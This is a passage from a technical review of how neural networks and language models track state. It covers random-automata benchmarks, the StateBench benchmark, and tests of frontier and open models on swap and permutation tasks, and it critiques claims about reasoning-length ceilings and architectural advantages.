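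Surprisingly, the most common ending program scores 84.7, higher than every language model with a basic prompt. It ignores the prefix and looks for an ending that occurs often in the examples. This works because many random three-state machines have short strings that lead to an accepting state from any state. A method can therefore score well on average over such machines without tracking state.

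Gupta and colleagues mention a machine without such strings, which adds its symbols modulo 3. But if all transition tables are equally likely, all three symbols permute the states in only $(6/27)^3$ of them, or about 1 in 90. They tested GPT-5 on 30 automata. A random sample of that size has about a 72 per cent chance of containing no permutation machine, though their filtering may change this somewhat, so the 96.7 per cent is no evidence about permutation machines.

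The labels also make some machines easier. If a machine has two states, one accepting and one not, the latest label identifies the state, so a model can even solve parity by looking up what followed "1a" before. A label can leave the state ambiguous only if the machine has at least three states.

### What predicts difficulty

Random automata differ in many ways at once, and Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, tried to find out which differences matter. They generated 2,100 probabilistic automata with 2 to 16 states, drew 20,000 strings from each, and trained about 15,000 LSTMs and as many transformers. Here each network learned one language during training. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the automaton's distribution over strings, p, and the network's, q:

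$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

One property they controlled was rank. Each state has a list of scores, one for every possible next symbol and one for stopping, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These lists form the columns of a matrix, whose rank R is the number of linearly independent columns. Borenstein and colleagues prove that a network whose scores are a linear function of its hidden state needs at least R numbers in that hidden state to reproduce the distribution exactly.

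They then fitted a linear regression. The table gives the predicted change in divergence, in bits, when a property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed:

| Property | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Expected string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Number of symbols | +0.22 (not significant) | +2.10 |
| Entropy of the automaton | −0.88 | −7.89 |
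| Size of the network's hidden state | −0.63 | −2.76 |
| Divergence when all properties are average | 8.72 | 13.5 |

The number of states matters little, as in MLRegTest. The rank of an automaton's scores matters much more, although it doesn't affect how the automaton moves between states. Borenstein and colleagues gave up to eight automata the same transition table and varied only the rank. Tracking the state is equally hard for automata that share a table, but the networks' divergence still tends to rise with rank.

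The divergence of a whole string is the sum of the divergences at its positions, so a network that is equally wrong at every symbol scores worse on longer strings. This must account for some of the effect of length in the table, but it doesn't explain why length hurts transformers so much more than LSTMs.

Borenstein and colleagues discarded the half of the automata with the longest expected strings because transformers have a limited context. Length is the strongest predictor of how well transformers perform, so their average performance would probably have been worse without this filter.

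In the regression, the models' ranking depends on the sample. If strings are one standard deviation shorter and nothing else changes, it predicts 5.5 bits for the LSTM and 1.8 for the transformer, so the transformer would do better (lower is better). But shorter strings usually have lower entropy too. If length and entropy both fall by one standard deviation, the predictions are 6.4 and 9.7, and the LSTM is again better.

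### Changing one property at a time

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a network learns part of an automaton depending on how often that part occurs in training. The usual method does not isolate the effect of frequency, because automata that rarely visit a state also differ from the others in other ways. That method draws many automata, records how often each one visits the state in question, and compares the networks' scores.

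Their alternative works like the FLaRe sampler, but it fixes the exact number of times a string uses certain transitions, such as those that leave one state, rather than the string's length. It first divides the total count among the strings, so the same automaton can produce training sets with many or few examples of one part of the automaton.

The two methods can disagree about whether error rises or falls with more examples. On random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, a network's error on a chosen symbol fell steadily as the sampler supplied more examples of it. In the usual comparison, the error rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell, because the automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues write that such curves "can reflect the sampler rather than the property itself".

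The same objection applies to the regression on rank and length. The finding about rank is safer than the one about length, because Borenstein and colleagues varied rank while keeping the transitions fixed. The coefficients for length and entropy describe their sample and may not hold for others.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also split the divergence into contributions from individual states. The total weights each state by how often the automaton visits it, so a state that occurs once in 100 symbols adds only 0.01 bits per symbol even if the network is off by a full bit there. One experiment used an automaton with two branches, the first generating strings of a's and the second generating strings with an odd number of b's. As the number of examples from the second branch grew, the transformer's error in the odd state levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.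 In a random automaton with 40 states, the hardest state for the transformer was not the hardest for the LSTM. They trained each architecture at only one size and do not offer these results as a general comparison.

Two samples of random languages can therefore give different means even when their machines are equally hard to track. With the same transition tables, raising the typical rank by one standard deviation would raise the LSTM's predicted mean from 8.7 to 12.8 bits. Benchmark designers can guard against this by reporting the spread of rank and string length in their sample, dividing the divergence by string length, and comparing models on automata that differ in only one property. Scores for individual states would also show whether a model fails at the one counter in an otherwise easy machine.

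## StateBench: state tracking in trained and deployed language models

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026), changes one thing at a time, whereas random languages differ from each other in several ways at once. It rewrites a hard problem into three easier ones with the same number of variables and updates. It also tests commercial language models, which most of the experiments described so far left out.

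### One program in four versions

Each problem gives the starting values of some variables and a list of assignments that change them, and the model must give the final value of every variable. In the general version, nearly all assignments in a long problem belong to swaps. Swapping `a` and `b` takes three assignments and a temporary variable `t`: `t = a`, `a = b` and `b = t`. Another 1 to 64 assignments set a variable to a new constant.

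In this small example, the variables start at a = 3, b = 5, c = 8 and t = 0, and the increments are modulo 10:

| Step | General | Soluble | Aperiodic | r-trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = a | t = t + 3 | t = 3 | t = 0 |
| 2 | a = b | a = a + 2 | a = 5 | a = 3 |
| 3 | b = t | b = b + 8 | b = 3 | b = 5 |
| 4 | a = 7 | a = 7 | a = 7 | a = 3 |
| 5 | t = a | t = t + 4 | t = 7 | t = 0 |
| 6 | a = c | a = a + 1 | a = 8 | a = 3 |
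| 7 | c = t | c = c + 9 | c = 7 | c = 8 |
| Final a, b, c, t | 8, 3, 7, 7 | 8, 3, 7, 7 | 8, 3, 7, 7 | 3, 5, 8, 0 |

The soluble version replaces each copy with an increment that has the same effect. In step 3, for example, it adds 8 to b, which changes b from 5 to 3 modulo 10. The aperiodic version writes the copied value directly. In the r-trivial version, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value, so no value changes.

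In the first three versions, the variables have the same values after every step, but the way to find the final value of c differs. In the aperiodic version, the last line that mentions c gives the answer. In the soluble version, one has to take the last constant assigned to c and add the later increments. In the general version, one has to trace c back to t, and t back to a, which received the constant 7 in step 4. The r-trivial version needs no tracking, since any line that mentions c gives its value.

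The test set has problems with up to 64,000 assignments. The longest chains run to about 21,300 increments in the soluble version and 32,100 copies in the general one. Even the longest problems contain at most 64 constants, so a model can't rely on the kind of recent reset that made long random strings easy for the fan.

Despite its name, StateBench's top level mixes soluble and non-soluble problems. StateBench uses 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, and its general problems with two or four are soluble because they permute fewer than five objects. The temporary variable doesn't change this, because every swap overwrites it. The paper's figures pool all the variable counts, so they don't show how much harder the non-soluble problems are.

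### Small models trained on StateBench

In the first experiment, models of 275 million parameters were trained on 8 to 256 assignments and tested on up to 64,000. The models chose among five possible final states, so guessing scores 20 per cent. The hybrid models combine Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers that have no position encodings.

| Model | r-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General |
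|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encodings | fails just beyond 256 | fails on longer problems | not fully learned even up to 256 |
| Transformer, rotary encodings | good to roughly 10 times the training length | fails on longer problems | not fully learned even up to 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 256, then falls at once |
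| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 64,000 | good to roughly 10 times the training length |
| Hybrid, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | falls sooner than the other hybrid |
| Hybrid, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | holds up for longer |

On long r-trivial problems, the transformers without position encodings only have to find one mention of each variable, so they are failing at lookup.

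The success of models with non-negative eigenvalues on soluble problems is more surprising. Rounding could explain it, but the way StateBench makes these problems suggests a simpler explanation, which the paper does not test. Each increment takes a variable to a value that the general version would have copied from another variable. Suppose a holds 20, b holds 50, the arithmetic is modulo 100, and the program keeps swapping them. In the soluble version, the increments to a alternate between 30, which takes it from 20 to 50, and 70, which takes it back to 20. The model can therefore tell the value of a from the latest increment alone, without adding up the earlier ones.

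With more variables, several pairs of values may differ by the same amount, but usually only one sequence of values fits a few successive increments. A model can solve such problems by overwriting its memories, which non-negative eigenvalues allow. If the networks do this, their perfect scores are weak evidence of modular counting. Random increments would remove this shortcut and show whether the networks rely on it.

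Among the general problems, models did worse on those with higher sensitivity, which is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. Median sensitivity is 0.08 for the r-trivial and aperiodic versions, 0.76 for the soluble version and 0.75 for the general one. Showing the less sensitive problems first during training helped only the transformers with rotary encodings, and only slightly.

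### Models trained on ordinary text

The second experiment tested Olmo 3 7B, Olmo Hybrid 7B and several smaller models trained on the same text, without training any of them on StateBench. Most of their training used texts of up to 8,000 tokens, and a later stage used texts of up to 64,000. The test texts were up to 128,000 tokens long.

All the models except the smallest transformer, which fell to chance beyond 8,000 tokens, did well on r-trivial problems. On aperiodic problems, the two 7B models reached only about 90 per cent, and every model got worse as the problems grew. On general problems, every model was at chance at every length. The smaller set included a Gated DeltaNet with 275 million parameters and the wider eigenvalue range. A network of that kind learned general problems perfectly at the training lengths in the first experiment, so the architecture does not explain the failure.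 These models evidently did not learn to follow swaps from ordinary text, or at least not in a way that the test could detect.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* gives a possible reason. It found that language models retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating a record of the world as they read. This can work when the answer is in the last assignment to a variable, but it is poorly suited to a chain of a thousand copies.

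Accuracy depended heavily on how a problem was worded. StateBench presents each problem in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet instructions ("Enter 8 in cell A1") and descriptions of people moving between rooms. Another format imitates RULER, a test of long-context recall that hides "magic numbers" in unrelated text. Small models were nearly perfect on r-trivial problems in the RULER style but near chance when the same problems were written as spreadsheet instructions. The results above use each model's best format, so they overstate typical performance, and a test with only one format could have ranked these models quite differently.

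### Frontier models, with and without written steps

The third experiment tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write out the final state instead of choosing it from five options. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On soluble and general problems, their accuracy fell to chance when the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each assignment takes up to 15 tokens, so inputs of those lengths contain at least 700 to 4,400 assignments.

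The paper calls them reasoning models but does not state how much reasoning they could do or whether they had tools. Those settings can decide the result. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave Qwen3.8-27B lists of permutations of five objects. Without visible reasoning, the model composed two permutations correctly in only 3 of 100 cases, and it usually copied the second one as its answer. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right and made no mistakes in the tests with 8, 16 and 32 permutations, using about 240 tokens each. At 128 permutations it got every step right in 6 of 8 cases, and at 256 in 1 of 4.

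Lee, who works at the company Attractor Dynamics, also tested newer commercial models in November 2026. Each document, written in Korean, puts five people in rooms and then lists up to 1,000 swaps between two people. In one condition the model could reason but was told not to run code or use tools. In the other it only listed the swaps, 50 lines at a time, and an ordinary program composed them. These are the numbers of documents solved, out of five, with 1,000 swaps each:

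| Model | Reasoning alone | Model lists, program composes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 | 4 | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0 | 5 |

In one of the five documents, everyone ends up where they started, so a score of 1 may not show any state tracking. The sample is also small enough that a model that was right only 55 per cent of the time would still solve all five documents about once in 20 attempts. Nemotron's score of 0 partly reflects its output limit, because it reached 32,768 tokens on every document without giving an answer.

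Both studies tested Claude Opus 5.5. In StateBench's notation, 1,000 swaps are 3,000 assignments, which is within the range where StateBench found that the four models dropped to chance. Yet Opus solved all five of Lee's documents. StateBench's problems may be harder, since they have up to 16 variables where Lee's have five people, and they mix in constants. Opus may also have had less room to reason in StateBench. Until someone repeats the StateBench test with stated reasoning budgets, its result can't be taken as a limit of these models.

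Sonnet 5.5 needed a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens to compose 1,000 swaps itself. Having a program compose them also cut the mean cost per document from 33 to 15 cents and the median time from 136 to 10 seconds. These documents did not require a language model, since a regular expression and a short program also solved every one. Real comments from issue trackers have no fixed pattern for a regular expression to match, and reading them was itself hard. A model trained for the purpose identified the recorded value in 68.8 per cent of cases, against 61.0 per cent for a baseline that used only frequencies.

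An exact program does not correct a misread input. Lee ran a small model with a trained reader on streams of 43,687 permutations. In one stream, the reader got event 278 wrong, and the computed state was wrong from there to the end because no later permutation could correct the mistake.

### A claimed ceiling at about 30 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that written reasoning has an architectural limit. They gave twelve models puzzles in which one has to turn one arrangement of 8, 12 or 16 objects into another by swapping neighbours. Accuracy fell below 50 per cent once the shortest solution had between 19 and 31 moves, depending on the model. Their explanation is that attention to the current state weakens as the reasoning gets longer, so the error rate per step rises from $\epsilon_0$ in proportion to the number of steps. This gives

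$$P(\text{no error in } d \text{ steps}) \le \exp\left(-\epsilon_0 d - \frac{c\,d^2}{2}\right)$$

where c is the increase in the error rate per step. For GPT-4o they fitted $\epsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $c = 0.001$, which puts the bound at 22 steps at $e^{-0.68}$, or about one half.

On puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, the models solved 17 to 42 per cent by reasoning and 76 to 94 per cent with access to a solver. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues take this as support for a limit that training cannot raise.

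The evidence for a ceiling is weak. A model has to find the moves in these puzzles, whereas a word problem supplies them. The solver returns a finished list of moves, so the comparison does not show how much keeping the state outside the model helps on its own. Guo and colleagues attributed 21 per cent of failures to stopping too early and 11 per cent to reasoning in circles, neither of which has to involve losing track of the arrangement.

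The link to the architecture is also weak. StateBench estimates that the measured spreading of attention accounts for only about 11 per cent of the growth in errors. It reports that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's width, but this result comes from four models, and the paper says a formula based on the number of parameters fits at least as well. The fine-tuning result comes from one small model and one modest set of examples.

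Theory gives no reason to expect such a limit. Lee notes that earlier work proved, under standard conjectures, that a transformer can recognise every regular language if it is allowed to write a number of steps proportional to the input length.

Newer models have also gone far past 31 steps, and three of Lee's models each completed 1,000 steps in five out of five attempts. Guo and colleagues include composing permutations among the tasks their account covers. With a constant error rate, a model that succeeds half the time at 31 steps would complete 1,000 steps about once in five billion attempts, and less often if the error rate grows.

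Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found something similar with an older and much smaller model. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a hash function that updates four 32-bit numbers through 64 rounds. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to pass the right numbers from one call to the next, 196 times in all. It produced the correct hash in 21 of the 34 runs that finished on the main provider. Another 71 runs there never produced a hash, some because they were abandoned during development. When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, the success rate collapsed. The weights were the same, so success on this task is not a fixed property of the architecture.

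The search that the puzzles require is not a fixed limit for language models either. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning problems and the best conventional planner solved 234.

The practical limit still depends on the model, its budget and what it writes down. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), accuracy on seven-step problems fell when the written steps left out part of the current state, so that each step had to recover information the previous step could have recorded. Guo and colleagues' advice to use a program for exact tracking is sound even if there is no ceiling, since a program uses fewer resources and worked for several models that failed by reasoning.

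### Does real code need this kind of tracking?

To connect StateBench with real programs, the paper measured the sensitivity of functions in CruxEval, a benchmark in which a model predicts the output of short Python functions. Some have very low sensitivity, like StateBench's aperiodic problems, and others have very high sensitivity, like its soluble and general problems. The paper concludes that periodic tracking, which includes counting and swapping, matters for code.

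High sensitivity is not enough to show that. Take a program with three lines:

```
a = 3
b = a + 1
c = b * 2
```

If the program returns c, every line affects the answer, so the sensitivity is at its maximum. Yet each variable is written only once and nothing cycles. The theorem behind the comparison concerns how sensitivity grows with input length in the word problem of one fixed monoid, so it doesn't cover a collection of short functions. The CruxEval figures do show that a model often can't skip steps when it predicts what a function returns. How often real code requires counting or permutations is unknown.

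A model can learn permutation tracking from text that looks like code. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (February 2026) trained models of 280 million parameters by next-token prediction on 15,000 records of Python sessions, in which commands shuffle five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. DeltaNet with the wider eigenvalue range learned the task in all five runs and stayed accurate on sessions longer than those in training. A transformer and a DeltaNet with the original range did not learn it.

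One attention-like head in the twelfth layer tracked the state. It applied reflections, with β close to 2 for most symbols. Restricting β in this head sharply lowered accuracy, but restricting it in any other head had no effect.

Real code often hides state updates, a difficulty that hard benchmarks built from visible swaps leave out. A program may swap two variables only if a random number is below one half, so the reader has to keep a probability for each possible order. A later print statement may rule some orders out. A linear RNN can set the excluded probabilities to zero, but it cannot divide the rest by their sum to bring the total back to 1, because division by the state is not a linear operation. If each print statement rules out half the remaining probability, the total shrinks to about a billionth after 30 print statements. A nonlinear RNN can prevent this by rescaling the probabilities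 as it goes.

Better state tracking might still help with ordinary tasks, and Olmo Hybrid allows a fairly clean comparison, because its training closely follows that of Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues found that the hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. These are the scores of the two 7B models after the final, long-context stage of training:

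| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| MMLU Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| LBPP (programming problems held out during development) | 17.7 | 16.8 |

The hybrid's largest gains are in multiple-choice knowledge questions, but if state tracking were the direct cause, we would expect them in code. Its results on code are mixed, and after the first stage of training it was 2.5 points behind. Both models are also at chance on StateBench's general problems, so the hybrid's lead is unlikely to come from an ability to follow swaps. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the architecture helps indirectly, because a more expressive model learns more efficiently even on unrelated tasks. That may be right, but the recurrent layers also change how the model stores information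 and represents position, and comparing two finished models can't separate these effects.

The hybrid's largest reported gain has at least two causes. Olmo 3, which stretches its rotary position encodings to handle long texts, scores 70.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens. The released hybrid, which drops these encodings, scores 85.0. A version of the hybrid that stretches them as Olmo 3 does scores 76.9. The change of architecture therefore accounts for 6.0 of the 14.1 points, and dropping the encodings accounts for the other 8.1. In any case, RULER mostly tests how well a model finds information in a long text.

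In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) compared xLSTM, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. They found xLSTM best in nearly every setting and credited its ability to track state and keep running counts. Several of them work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. Among hybrids with 400 million parameters, those using xLSTM led on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points (two or three problems) when each model had 64 attempts per problem. In time-series forecasting, xLSTM's lead disappeared at the largest size tested.

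The synthetic tests do separate the architectures. After training at length 128, an xLSTM with nonlinear recurrent layers solved parity, arithmetic modulo 5 and permutations of three objects perfectly at length 2,048. Gated DeltaNet with the wider eigenvalue range learned parity and the permutations at length 128, but at length 2,048 it scored 0.47 on parity and 0.67 on the permutations. An xLSTM without the recurrent layers failed all three tasks.

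Yet the xLSTM without recurrent layers did best in another of Hartl and colleagues' experiments on code, in which they trained several architectures to imitate a transformer, Qwen3-4B. It averaged 0.768 on four programming benchmarks, ahead of Gated DeltaNet at 0.755. Giving Gated DeltaNet negative eigenvalues, which lets it track parity, raised its average to just 0.756. The xLSTM's advantage did not come from the ability to solve these state-tracking tasks.
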